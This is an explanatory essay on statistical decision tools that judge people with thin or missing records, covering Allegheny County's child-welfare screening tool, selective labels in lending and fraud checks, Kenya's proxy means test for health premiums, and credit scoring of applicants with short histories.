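Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the tool, support the county's case with data on about 80,000 neglect reports. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool cut this gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, roughly half, although the evidence for this is weaker. Investigations that confirmed no allegation became 18 per cent less common for both groups. The overall gap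 in investigations grew again in later years, but the 65 per cent reduction among the highest-risk reports lasted. The county had quoted a reduction of 83 per cent from a 2023 draft.

These findings are compatible with the audit, because the auditors measured who gets high scores and the developers measured how decisions changed. Neither group made the comparison that matters here, between families in equal danger who had different amounts of data on file. The developers' measure of missed danger has the same weakness as the tool's target, because it counts a dismissed report as a mistake only if a child entered foster care within six months. If nobody reported the family again, the child probably counts as safe.

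A better test uses an outcome that the agency doesn't control. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in Larimer County, Colorado, in which Grimon and Mills gave staff access to a similar score for randomly chosen reports. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell. This is good evidence that such a score can protect children, though it comes from another county with a different tool. Separate results for families with few public records would make it even more useful.

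Staff can't be relied on to correct for thin records. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they explained away scores they disagreed with by saying the software gave too much weight to the past. Caseworkers can discount an old record this way, but they will find it harder to notice that a record is missing.

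The county's website still describes the tool as in use and says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years" (Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). The county would like to know this, but the model predicts removal. A new staff member who reads the description could therefore take a low score as evidence that a child is safe.

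### Outcomes that past decisions hide

The tool's developers could train it only on reports that the county had investigated, which made up 44 per cent of neglect reports in the data that Rittenhouse and colleagues used. For most of the rest, nobody knows what an investigator would have found. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, meaning that an organisation sees an outcome only for people it has already chosen in some way. A lender that has refused everyone without a score for ten years has never seen whether such people repay, so it has no evidence of whether Norma would and no way to find out.

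Fraud data have the same problem. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claimants, and 5 per cent of the claims in each are false. An agency checks 400 randomly chosen claimants in the north and finds 20 false claims, then checks 40 in the south and finds 2. If the developer labels everyone else honest, the north appears to have ten times as much fraud (2 per cent against 0.2 per cent), and an agency using the model will send even more inspectors there. Using only the claimants who were checked gives the correct rate of 5 per cent in both districts, because the checks were random. If inspectors had picked people who looked suspicious, the rate among them would be a poor estimate of the rate among everyone else.

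An auditor can at least work out how much is unknown. If a lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 540 of them repay, the share of all applicants who would have repaid is between 54 and 94 per cent. The lower figure assumes that none of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, and the higher figure assumes that all of them would have. If a vendor reports 90 per cent accuracy on the 600 accepted applicants, that figure does not cover the 400 rejected ones.

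### Learning about people the system used to refuse

The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of the people the system would refuse. Suppose the lender makes 400 loans of $1,000 to applicants without scores, earning $100 on each loan that is repaid and losing $600 on each that isn't. If 80 per cent repay, it loses $16,000 and learns the group's repayment rate to within about four percentage points. It may also find that applicants who have paid rent for years repay 92 per cent of the time, which would earn it an average of $44 a loan. The loans should be small, because a default also harms the borrower.

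Random selection is harder to justify where a mistake is serious. A county can't ignore reports about children at random, and a random investigation is an ordeal for an innocent family. Random checks suit cases where they are cheap and harmless, such as a nurse's visit to residents whom the county ranked low for home help. HMRC could have used random checks in its pilot. It drew a random sample of claimants but investigated only those with no recorded return flight, so it couldn't learn how many emigrants the travel data had missed.

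An *exploration bonus* directs the experiment towards people about whom the model is least certain. The system ranks applicants by predicted repayment plus a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted repayment + *k* × uncertainty

Here *k* sets how much expected repayment the lender will give up to learn about unfamiliar applicants. Suppose *k* is 1 and one applicant resembles 225 past borrowers, 90 per cent of whom repaid. The uncertainty, measured as the standard error, is about 2 points, so the score is 90 + 2 = 92. Another applicant resembles only 12 past borrowers, with a predicted repayment rate of 85 per cent and an uncertainty of about 10 points. This applicant's score is 85 + 10 = 95, so they go first. After 150 loans to similar applicants, the uncertainty falls to about 3 points. If the predicted rate is still 85 per cent, the score drops to 88 and the lender again prefers the first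 kind of applicant. If the rate is 93 per cent, the new group still ranks first, now because of its higher repayment rate.

Li, Raymond and Bergman tested this idea in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), using past job applications to a Fortune 500 company. An ordinary model selected the candidates with the best predicted chances. A larger share of them were hired than of the people the company had chosen to interview, but the model selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. A model with an exploration bonus also improved the hiring rate, and it selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the company had. So exploration need not mean accepting worse candidates. However, the test was a simulation on old data, and its main target was whether the company hired someone, which is again the institution's own decision and may differ from how well that person would do the job.

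A cheaper method, *reject inference*, estimates how refused applicants would have behaved and adds those estimates to the training data. The reasoning can be circular, because the estimates come from a model of people the lender accepted. *Fighting Sampling Bias* tested a careful version against data from a lender that had approved some applicants at random, which showed how people it would normally refuse had behaved. Predictions improved modestly. Correcting how the lender evaluated its model helped more, and the paper estimates that using the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept could raise profits by about 8 per cent. The researchers needed the random approvals to check either method properly, so a lender has good reason to make a few even if it relies mostly on inference.

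All these methods improve the model's weights but add no facts to Norma's file. If her group's average is good enough for a loan, the missing facts may not matter. If it isn't, she still needs another way to show that she is a better risk than the group's average.

### Questions for testing a proposed target

1. **Who has to act before this outcome enters the data?** For medical cost it is the patient and a doctor, and for fraud it is an investigator. The more people have to act, the more likely the target is to miss someone with little contact.
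2. **Do people with the same score have the same need?** Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients. To test for thin records, the county could take residents with equal scores, split them by the number of doctor's visits on file, and send nurses to a random sample of each group. If the residents with few visits are frailer, the target is at fault, however accurate the predictions are.
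3. **Would another reasonable target choose different people?** Training a second model on the same data is usually cheap. If cost and diagnosed illness produce very different lists, someone with responsibility for the programme should choose between them and record why.
4. **For what share of people is the outcome unknown because of an earlier decision?** The vendor should report this by group, along with any random sample it has used to fill the gap.
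5. **Do the people with the highest scores gain the most from help?** The hospital assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from care management. That may be wrong for home help, since someone with a very high score may already have a full-time carer, while a few hours a week could keep Norma out of hospital. The county can find out by offering the service at random to some of the residents near the cut-off and comparing how they get on.

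## Estimating income where no income record exists

Kenya charges households for health insurance in proportion to their income, but the government has no record of what most of them earn. About 83 per cent of workers are in the informal economy, without payslips or reliable earnings records, according to The Elephant, a Kenyan publication. Since October 2024 the Social Health Authority (SHA), which runs the public scheme, has estimated their incomes with a proxy means test. People answer questions about their roof, toilet and radio, and software calculates their bill from the answers.

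At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use tests that estimate household income, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), mostly to decide who gets cash or other help. Kenya also uses one to decide what people must pay, so a poor household can be charged too much and become poorer if the test overestimates its income.

### How to build a proxy means test

The economist Margaret Grosh and a colleague formalised the method in the 1990s, while Grosh was at the World Bank. It has three steps.

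1. A statistics office surveys a sample of households in detail and adds up everything each one consumes. Analysts usually prefer consumption to income because people report their spending more accurately than their earnings.
2. An analyst fits a regression, which finds the weight for each trait that best reproduces the surveyed consumption.
3. The agency asks everyone else about the traits alone and applies the weights.

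The third step is cheap. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) assumes that a detailed consumption survey costs $416 per household, while an eligibility questionnaire costs $7.93.

The regression normally predicts the logarithm of consumption, which stops a few rich households from dominating the fit. An invented formula for monthly consumption per person, in Kenyan shillings (KSh), might be:

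ln(consumption) = 8.9 + 0.30 × cement floor + 0.35 × electricity − 0.10 × household size

A family of four with a cement floor and electricity scores 9.15, or about KSh9,400 each. Kenya's rate is 2.75 per cent, so the family would pay about KSh1,035 a month. With neither, it would pay about KSh540. If the main earner in the first family loses their job, the house still has its cement floor and wiring, so the bill stays at KSh1,035. A proxy test is therefore better at finding long-standing poverty than a recent loss of income.

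### Why the model overestimates the poorest

Least-squares regression, the usual way of fitting these models, inherently pulls predictions towards the average. Let *y* be the logarithm of a household's true consumption, *ŷ* the prediction, and *e* = *y* − *ŷ* the error. R-squared is the share of the variation in *y* that the model explains, Var(*ŷ*) / Var(*y*).

Least squares leaves the errors uncorrelated with the predictions, because any remaining correlation would allow a better choice of weights. It follows that

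Cov(*ŷ*, *y*) = Cov(*ŷ*, *ŷ* + *e*) = Var(*ŷ*)

The best straight line for the prediction, given the truth, has a slope of Cov(*ŷ*, *y*) / Var(*y*). That is Var(*ŷ*) / Var(*y*), which is R-squared. Since predictions and true values have the same mean, μ, the line is

expected prediction = μ + R² × (*y* − μ)

This is exact if *y* and *ŷ* together follow a normal distribution, and otherwise it is the best straight-line approximation.

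A household that lives on a quarter of the typical level is ln(0.25) = −1.386 from the mean on the log scale. With an R-squared of 0.46, its expected prediction is only 0.46 × −1.386 = −0.638 from the mean. That converts to e^−0.638 = 0.53, or about 53 per cent of the typical level, which is 2.1 times the household's true level. A premium of 2.75 per cent of the prediction then takes about 5.8 per cent of what the household has. Raising R-squared to 0.66 lowers the prediction to 40 per cent of the typical level and the premium to 4.4 per cent of what the household has.

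| R-squared | Poor household: true level 25%, predicted | Premium as share of its means | Rich household: true level 400%, predicted | Premium as share of its means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11.0% | 100% | 0.7% |
| 0.46 | 53% | 5.8% | 189% | 1.3% |
| 0.66 | 40% | 4.4% | 250% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 25% | 2.75% | 400% | 2.75% |

The first row represents a flat fee, because a model that explains none of the variation in income results in the same bill for everyone. Even a weak proxy test therefore places a smaller burden on the poor than a flat fee set for the typical household.

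An agency can easily miss this error if it sorts households by predicted consumption and checks the average in each group. Households predicted to be at 53 per cent of the typical level do average 53 per cent on the log scale, because some are poorer than predicted and some richer. To detect the error, the agency has to sort households by surveyed consumption instead.

### The audit of Kenya's model

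In May 2026 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published an audit of the SHA's model with Africa Uncensored and The Guardian. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) explains that the authority released details of the model only under pressure from Kenya's Ombudsman. It disclosed the formula, the 43 variables and the 17,000-household survey behind them, but withheld the weights.

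The journalists estimated the weights themselves. They split the survey into urban and rural households, fitted a regression to 80 per cent of each group and tested it on the rest. According to the method statement from Lighthouse Reports, R-squared was 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones. The model overpredicted consumption for 80 per cent of the poorest households and predicted it correctly for 16 per cent. It underpredicted consumption for more than 60 per cent of the wealthiest.

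Of the poorest 40 per cent of households, the model wrongly placed 39 per cent above that group, a figure known as the exclusion error. A lottery with the same number of places would have missed 60 per cent, so the traits do help identify poor households. But the model did worse with the poorest quarter, placing more than half of them above the 25th percentile.

Errors were more likely for poor households that had something wealthier households usually have, such as electricity, a secondary education or a home in a richer county. For example, the reconstructed model would charge an elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a County more than 2.5 times what they should pay. The couple sometimes skip meals, but they have a covered toilet and a radio, and he completed a year of vocational school.

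The audit has several limits, most of which Lighthouse Reports acknowledges. The SHA may have cleaned the data or adjusted the predictions in ways it did not disclose. Small differences in the weights shouldn't matter much, because the pull depends on R-squared, not any particular weight, but a later adjustment to the predictions could offset the pull. The test also used answers given to survey staff, whereas real applicants fill in an online form and may make mistakes or not be fully truthful. The SHA says it tries to draw the answers from government databases.

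Survey data also contain errors, which probably exaggerate the result. Some households look very poor only because they forgot purchases or had an unusual month, and a model that places them higher may be more accurate. The audit didn't compare the proxy test with any other method, so it can't show that Kenya should have chosen a different one.

Lighthouse Reports writes that the system "was designed to systematically overcharge the poorest". The tendency to overcharge the poor would have appeared whatever anyone intended, but there is evidence that officials knew about it and accepted it. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design for a consultancy, told The Elephant that the government had to choose which group to classify correctly and chose the rich. He reasoned that a rich person with a low bill will never report it, while a poor person with a high one can appeal.

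That argument depends on a working appeals process, but one pregnant woman in Nairobi had her appeal refused without a reason. It also assumes that poor households can pay the higher bill while they appeal. Peris Nduta, who washes clothes for a living, broke her leg and learned that she had to pay KSh7,800 for a year's cover before she could have surgery. Friends raised less than half of it, and she has not been able to afford further payments.

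### The health authority's defence

The SHA's best argument is that the old system was worse. In a statement quoted by Nairobi Leo, it points out that the previous insurer charged KSh500 a month to an informal worker earning KSh10,000 (5 per cent) and KSh1,700 to someone earning KSh1,000,000 (0.17 per cent). The new rate is 2.75 per cent for everyone, with a minimum of KSh300 a month. The authority also says that 54 per cent of formally employed contributors now pay less.

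Most informal households get fairly small bills. *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026) reports that, by the authority's figures, 45 per cent of households are in the KSh300–500 band and 47 per cent in the KSh501–850 band. But these figures don't show whether the right households get the low bills. The informal worker on KSh10,000 in the authority's example would pay 3 per cent of her income if the model assessed her correctly. If it billed her KSh650, she would pay 6.5 per cent, more than under the old flat fee.

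The authority says it allows for this by charging the lowest rate in each band. Under its published bands, that would give a discount of at most about 41 per cent in the two lowest bands, which hold 92 per cent of households. A household whose income the model has put at 2.1 times its true level needs a discount of about 53 per cent to offset the error. The bands used for billing are probably narrower than the published ones, because The Elephant reports bills of KSh650, which is not the bottom of any published band.

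Some of the criticism is also overstated. A health volunteer told The Elephant that most of the people she registers in a poor part of Nairobi are billed KSh650, which the article puts at 10 per cent or more of income for people below the poverty line. That is roughly right for someone living alone, since the urban line is KSh7,193 a month. But the line is per person and the premium covers a household, so a family of four just under the line would pay about 2.3 per cent.

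The government is supposed to pay the premiums of the very poorest households. Bosire, in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*, reports that the SHA uses social protection records to find these households, and that other informal workers can pay in instalments. According to the health ministry, in allAfrica's *How SHA Works* (2026), state support keeps households from losing care because they cannot pay. Mzalendo (2026), which monitors Kenya's parliament, cites a report that the government had spent KSh3.56 billion on such premiums by March 2026. At the minimum rate, that would cover about 990,000 households for a year, a fifth of the five million that an earlier programme hoped to reach. Under the law, a proxy means test also identifies the poorest households, so a family whose income the model overestimates can lose the subsidy and get a higher bill.

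Few informal members seem to be paying premiums. allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026), a guide by the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, notes that President William Ruto cited 33.7 million registrations as evidence of protection from medical bills. Yet the authority's report to the end of March 2026 counted only 4.78 million active contributors among 16.81 million principal members. About 4.2 million of those members are salaried staff, whose employers deduct their premiums. If nearly all of them were active, only about 600,000 of the 12.6 million informal members, or 5 per cent, were paying.

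The proxy test doesn't fully explain that. The Kenyan public finance institute IPF (2025) writes that no national insurance scheme has enrolled the whole informal sector. Voluntary schemes attract few informal workers, who find them expensive or see little value in insurance, and penalties are hard to enforce.

### The consultants' repair

IDinsight, a consultancy the SHA hired to evaluate the model, warned before the launch that it was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The consultants said the survey contained too many middle-income households and very few from pockets of poverty, and that economic shocks since 2020 had made it out of date.

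No newer national survey existed, so IDinsight proposed changes to the model. A first stage would sort households into low, middle and high incomes, and a second would place each one in a narrower band. Fixed rules would then override some results. For example, any household whose head was retired, out of work or a housewife would move to the KSh5,000–10,000 income band. IDinsight estimated that predictions for low-income households would improve by 7 per cent but did not guarantee that the model would be better overall.

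When Lighthouse Reports rebuilt the repaired model, it performed worse than the original. It put 47 per cent of households in the correct band, compared with 54 per cent for the original, and set bills too high for a larger share of low-income households. This finding and IDinsight's may both be right, because IDinsight had collected some newer data of its own and the journalists tested on the 2021 survey. Neither test shows how the repaired model would perform on a current national sample. It isn't clear whether the authority ever used the repaired model. IDinsight says it delivered the code in September 2024, but in November 2025 the SHA described the original model as the one in use.

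No version of the model can use the same 43 answers to detect a recent loss of income, but a larger survey with more poor households would improve the model's weights. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, using all of the training data instead of 90 per cent cut the cost of an anti-poverty programme by 1 per cent. That is a small gain, but surveys are very cheap compared with the programmes they are used to guide.

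### Community selection and self-declaration

Neighbours may know that someone has lost a job, which a survey question about floors can't reveal. Kenya tried to use such local knowledge in 2020–21, when counties asked health volunteers and village elders to list poor households for free insurance. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Who Is Poor?*, based on interviews and documents, describes how chiefs, county officials and members of parliament influenced the lists, sometimes to reward supporters. The programme enrolled 882,291 households, but only 48 per cent completed biometric registration, and many never learned that they had cover.

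The study is good evidence of how community selection can go wrong, but it didn't measure how many of the chosen households were poor. The low registration rate also reflects paper forms and poor communication more than the elders' judgement. KEMRI-Wellcome recommends a standard electronic proxy test with community checks. That seems sensible if the community can only add households that the test missed, because a chief who could also remove households could punish opponents.

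Another option is to let people declare their own income. Economists usually object that people would understate it because officials can't easily check. This objection is weaker in Kenya than elsewhere, because applicants already report most of their traits themselves, and someone willing to understate their income could also fail to report a radio they own. Earnings are still harder to check than some of those traits, such as the type of roof, which an official can see on a visit. The SHA could accept declarations from a random group of applicants and visit some of them to see how many were honest. IPF has already suggested pilots to find out what would persuade informal workers to enrol.

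### Universal schemes and tight budgets

A programme that serves everyone in a category, such as all children or everyone over 65, doesn't need to estimate income. In a review published by the Church of Sweden, all four universal schemes missed less than 10 per cent of the people they were meant to cover, and Georgia's pension and Mongolia's child payment missed less than 2 per cent. South Africa, which also uses bank data to check some applicants, missed 8 per cent of those eligible for its old-age grant and 13 per cent for its child grant. Those grants use a simple means test to screen out better-off people and reach over 70 per cent of their age groups. A report for the Australian aid agency, cited by Lighthouse Reports, found that proxy tests in four countries would miss 44 to 71 per cent of poor households.

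These figures make the universal schemes look somewhat better than they are, because a scheme that can afford to serve only a tenth of the population will leave out many poor people even if it ranks them perfectly. The comparison should focus on what a government gives up to pay for wider coverage.

Economists who defend proxy tests have a strong answer to this, which is that the tests save money. An article published by the IMF (2017) found that in several African countries a proxy test could usually cut inclusion errors by at least half, though it would also exclude many poor people. To estimate the savings, *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* calculates the annual cost of reducing extreme poverty to 1 per cent in each of 34 countries, including Kenya, that are home to 76 per cent of the world's extremely poor people. The table gives its estimates, some of which are calculated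 from percentages in the paper.

| How a programme sets payments | Annual cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of each household's consumption | 52 |
| Proxies, with payments that vary by household | 211 |
| Proxies, with one payment size in each country | about 293 |
| Region, and town or country, only | about 306 |
| The same supplement for everyone in a country | about 370 |
| A basic income at the poverty line for everyone | about 1,110 |

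Using proxies to target a supplement costs 57 per cent as much as paying the same supplement to everyone, and 19 per cent as much as a full basic income. A government with a fixed budget could therefore do much more for poor people by using proxies. Targeting by location alone costs 45 per cent more than using the full set of proxies, but it requires no questions about people's homes and is harder to cheat. Togo has used phone records in place of a questionnaire. In some of the poorest countries, most households are below the poverty line, so paying everyone costs little more than targeting.

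The study doesn't support everything that governments do with proxy tests. Payments of the usual size were too small to lift many people out of poverty, whatever the budget. The cheapest policy also excluded only households that the proxies could reliably place above the poverty line, even though this meant some money would go to people who weren't poor. If Khaoya's account is right, Kenya made the opposite choice by trying to avoid undercharging the rich.

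The budget argument is weaker for premiums than for cash. A household whose income is overestimated by a cash programme stays as poor as before, but one whose income is overestimated by an insurer gets a bill and may go without treatment if it can't pay. Business Today reports that the World Bank urged Kenya to subsidise premiums for informal workers and other vulnerable groups. Apparently few informal members pay now, so the lost revenue might be modest, although the SHA would still need money for their treatment.

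### Allowing for error in the household's favour

An agency that keeps its proxy test can change how it fits the model or how it uses the predictions. It can focus the model on the poorest households by giving errors in their predictions more weight or by training the model directly to reduce poverty, but the benefit may be small. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, a model trained to reduce poverty did about as well as an ordinary proxy test when every recipient got the same, sufficiently large amount. Letting payments vary between households saved more money.

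An analyst could also correct the pull toward the mean by stretching the predictions. With an R-squared of 0.46, this means dividing each household's predicted distance from the mean by 0.46. Estimates for poor households would then be right on average, but the random errors would become 2.2 times as large on the log scale, so some poor households would get very large bills. Stretching also leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't help a programme that serves a fixed number of the poorest households.

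It is safer to charge households on a deliberately low estimate of their income. If the SHA billed every informal household on half its predicted income, the household at a quarter of the typical level would pay about 2.9 per cent of its means instead of 5.8 per cent. The rich household in the earlier table would pay only about 0.65 per cent, and revenue from informal households would fall by half if the same people kept paying. An agency could limit the loss by giving the discount only to households below a certain predicted income. Fewer wealthy households would then get it, though some still would by mistake.

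The allowance can also depend on how uncertain each estimate is. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) proposes a rule of this kind for cash payments, under which two households with the same estimated income can receive different amounts. Suppose a programme tops up incomes to KSh10,000 and the model estimates two households' incomes at exactly that level. The first estimate is certain, so the household needs nothing. The second household is equally likely to have KSh6,000 or KSh14,000. Its expected shortfall is KSh2,000, half of the KSh4,000 it may be missing, but a rule that treats both estimates as exact would give it nothing.

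The same reasoning applies to premiums. The KSh300 minimum corresponds to a household income of about KSh10,900 a month, so the SHA could charge the minimum unless the low end of a household's likely income range is above that level. This would help people with unusual combinations of traits, such as a farmhand with a secondary education and electric light, because the survey contains few households like theirs, so their income estimates are less certain.

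## Scoring credit applicants with short or old histories

A lender that knows little about an applicant has the same problem as Kenya's health authority, because its best prediction is close to the average for similar people. With credit, unlike health premiums, the lender learns more each month, if someone is willing to make the first loan.

### How a credit file becomes a score

American lenders report the status of each loan to three national credit bureaus. A scoring model uses a person's bureau file to predict whether they will fall at least 90 days behind on any debt in the next two years. The model converts this prediction to a score, usually from 300 to 850, and each increase of a set number of points multiplies the odds of repayment by the same factor. For example, if 40 points doubled the odds and one in five borrowers with a score of 600 defaulted, one in nine would default at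 640 and one in 17 at 680.

The most common scores come from FICO, which launched its main score in 1989, and from VantageScore, which the three bureaus set up in 2006. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) lists the weights FICO publishes: 35 per cent for payment history, 30 for amounts owed, 15 for length of history, and 10 each for new credit and the mix of loan types. A new borrower therefore tends to lose points for having a short history and few kinds of loan.

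According to myFICO's *What are the minimum requirements for a FICO® Score?*, a credit file gets a score only if it has an account that is at least six months old and an account that a lender has reported on in the past six months. One account can meet both conditions. The file also can't contain a marker that the person has died, and myFICO warns that this can affect someone who shared an account with a person who died. For example, a widow could lose her score because a lender reported her husband's death on their shared account.

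VantageScore has a lower minimum than FICO. Experian's *VantageScore® vs. FICO®* lists it as one month of credit history, a debt in collection or a bankruptcy. *DID YOU KNOW* (Ulzheimer, 2021), a post on VantageScore's website, adds that the model can score dormant files, and repeats the company's estimate that it can score about 40 million more people than other common models. Norma's paid-off car loan doesn't meet FICO's minimum but might be enough for a VantageScore. A score won't necessarily help, though. Someone whose only entry is an unpaid bill with a debt collector can get a VantageScore, but it will probably be poor.

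FICO defends its minimum by arguing that a score needs recent data to reflect a person's current finances. In *Truth Squad*, it also disputes a claim that looser rules would bring mortgage lenders 3.4 million potential borrowers, saying that very few of these people would both qualify for a mortgage and want one. Both companies sell scores, so a lender should test their claims on its own applicants. The mortgage argument also has little bearing on Norma, who wants $3,000 for dental work.

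### What a lender can do without a score

A lender that gets no score can refuse the applicant, try another scoring model or have its staff review the application. Ulzheimer notes that a manual review often means a longer wait.

US law gives some help to applicants who know to ask for it. Under Regulation B, set out in the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender that considers credit history must also consider evidence that the history misrepresents the applicant, if the applicant asks. The same applies to accounts in the name of a spouse or former spouse that the applicant can show reflect their own creditworthiness, which could help a widow whose husband held all the credit cards.

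Norma's rent receipts are a harder case because a lender that never counts rent may be able to disregard them. A lender may restrict the types of credit reference it accepts, as long as it applies the same restrictions to everyone regardless of sex, marital status and the other protected characteristics. It has to consider information from outside the credit bureaus only if it would consider the same type of information from a bureau. Even a lender that considers the receipts does not have to approve the loan.

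### How quickly a good record outweighs the group average

Suppose a lender gives a borrower's own record a weight of *n*/(*n* + 24) after *n* months, and gives the rest of the weight to the default rate of the borrower's group:

estimated risk = *n*/(*n* + 24) × personal rate + 24/(*n* + 24) × group rate

The table applies this to a safe borrower in a risky group and a risky borrower in a safe group. The lender accepts anyone with an estimated risk of 8 per cent or less.

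| Months of history | Weight on own record | Personal rate 4%, group rate 12% | Personal rate 14%, group rate 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| 6 | 0.20 | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| 24 | 0.50 | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| 48 | 0.67 | 6.7% | 11.3% |

The lender refuses the safe borrower for two years. A thin file helps the risky borrower, who qualifies for the first eight months because the group average already passes the cut-off and there is little evidence against them yet.

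The safe borrower's two years start only when someone lends to her. If every lender uses the same cut-off and she has no other way to build a record, *n* stays at zero and she never qualifies.

The lender's estimates can still be correct on average. If 10.4 per cent of applicants with the same six-month record default, 10.4 per cent is the right prediction for each of them until the lender has information that distinguishes them. An auditor who compared predicted with actual default rates would find nothing wrong.

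The 24 in the formula depends on how informative each month is. Statisticians measure information as *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance, and the best estimate weights each source by its precision. If the group average has precision *h*₀ and each month of history adds *h*, the weight on the borrower's own record is

*nh*/(*nh* + *h*₀) = *n*/(*n* + *h*₀/*h*)

If *h*₀/*h* is 24, two years of payments are as informative as knowing the borrower's group. If each month were half as informative, the ratio would be 48 and the safe borrower would wait four years. That could happen to someone with an irregular income, for whom paying on time this month is weaker evidence of paying next month. Commercial models don't apply this formula directly, but those that keep their errors small will behave similarly.

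### Statistical discrimination

Economists use the term *statistical discrimination* for judging people partly by their group's average because information about each individual is poor. Edmund Phelps set out the idea in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972), using the example of an employer who sees each job applicant's score on an imperfect test. The employer's best estimate of an applicant's ability combines the test score with the group average. Even if two groups have the same average, applicants from the group with noisier test scores gain less from a high score and lose less from a low one.

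Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain pointed out in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977) that the errors employers make when they judge workers by a noisy test cancel out across a group. If employers pay workers according to their expected output, two groups with equal average ability earn the same on average, however noisy the test is for either group. Aigner and Cain argued that a noisier test would lower a group's average pay if employers disliked risk.

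Even a lender that is not averse to risk can treat groups unequally if it accepts only applicants whose estimated default risk is below a cut-off. Suppose two groups both have an average default risk of 10 per cent. The lender has good data on one group, so its estimates for that group vary widely around 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Its estimates for the group with thin files have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, a cut-off of 8 per cent accepts 31 per cent of the well-documented group and 9 per cent of the group with thin files. A cut-off of 12 per cent instead favours the group with thin files, accepting 91 per cent of them and 69 per cent of the well-documented group.

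### Blattner and Nelson's study of credit scores and mortgages

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much noisier VantageScore 3.0 credit scores are for some Americans than for others. They linked the TransUnion credit files of 50 million people, covering 2009 to 2017, to marketing data, property deeds and information about mortgage lenders. They estimated each person's ethnicity from their name and neighbourhood, and classed applicants in the bottom quarter of estimated income as low-income.

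To avoid the problem of selective labels, they also needed to know whether refused applicants would have repaid. They counted an applicant as a defaulter if the person fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. This is a rough substitute for mortgage default, since only 35 per cent of approved applicants who fell behind on their mortgage were also that late on another loan. The researchers also inferred refusals from the files, so they could not distinguish applicants who decided against a mortgage from those a lender turned down.

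The score ranked an applicant who later defaulted as riskier than one who didn't 86.3 per cent of the time among non-minority applicants and 80.5 per cent among minority applicants. The figures were 86.8 per cent for higher-income applicants and 78.7 per cent for low-income ones. Accuracy rose with the number of accounts on file, from about 72 per cent for people with one or two to 85 per cent for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were roughly twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

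#### Would a model for each group help?

The score's lower accuracy for minority applicants does not seem to come from fitting one formula to everyone. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training their own models on about 365,000 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 facts from each file. Their best single model ranked pairs of applicants correctly 84.0 per cent of the time for minority applicants and 88.7 per cent for others. With separate models for each group, the figures were 83.9 and 88.7. Giving both groups equal weight in the training data made no real difference either.

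The same facts probably predict default in much the same way in both groups, so lenders lose little accuracy by obeying the US ban on using race in credit decisions.

About half of the accuracy gap came from differences in what the files contained. Minority and low-income applicants more often had few accounts, a short history, a past default or no mortgage. The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted, and adding data on payday loans didn't reduce it. Blattner and Nelson offer only suggestive evidence that less stable incomes make default harder to predict from any data.

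#### What equal precision would do to approvals

The researchers then modelled a mortgage lender that combines an applicant's credit score with everything else it knows about them. To fit the model, they estimated the default rate of borrowers who only just qualified, using the extra loans that banks made shortly before inspections under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages lending in poorer areas. The rates were similar, at 6.9 per cent for minority borrowers and 6.3 per cent for others, so there was no sign that lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard. But the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that for other applicants.

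They used the model to simulate what would happen if scores were equally precise for both groups and applicants' true risks stayed the same.

| Approval rate (%) | Current scores | Equally precise scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-minority applicants | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| Minority applicants | 37.4 | 45.4 |
| *Gap (points)* | *17.1* | *9.1* |
| Higher-income applicants | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Low-income applicants | 35.7 | 36.5 |
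| *Gap (points)* | *17.8* | *17.0* |

The approval gap fell by 47 per cent for minority applicants but by only 4 per cent for low-income applicants. Blattner and Nelson's summary, that the gap for disadvantaged groups fell by about half, is therefore true only of minority applicants. More precise scores reveal bad risks as well as good ones. For low-income applicants, the rate of mistaken approvals fell from 9.9 to 5.5 per cent, while mistaken refusals rose from 6.2 to 8.6 per cent. The low-income results are also less reliable, because the inspections had a weaker measured effect on lending to this group.

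Another simulation supports manual review. When the lender could use only the credit score, mistaken refusals rose from 9.7 to 14.0 per cent for minority applicants and from 6.2 to 12.6 per cent for low-income applicants.

### Whether a better model can make up for a thin file

Blattner and Nelson concluded that better algorithms can't fix the problem without better data, but Albanesi and Vamossy disagree. They trained a machine-learning model on Experian files from a panel of a million households, using only information the law allows in a score, and tested each prediction on data from two years later. The table shows how often their model and a widely used credit score ranked pairs of people correctly.

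| Group | Credit score (%) | Machine-learning model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by income | 73.5 | 85.5 |
| Everyone else | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| Under 30 | 82.4 | 88.1 |
| 30 and over | 86.5 | 91.3 |
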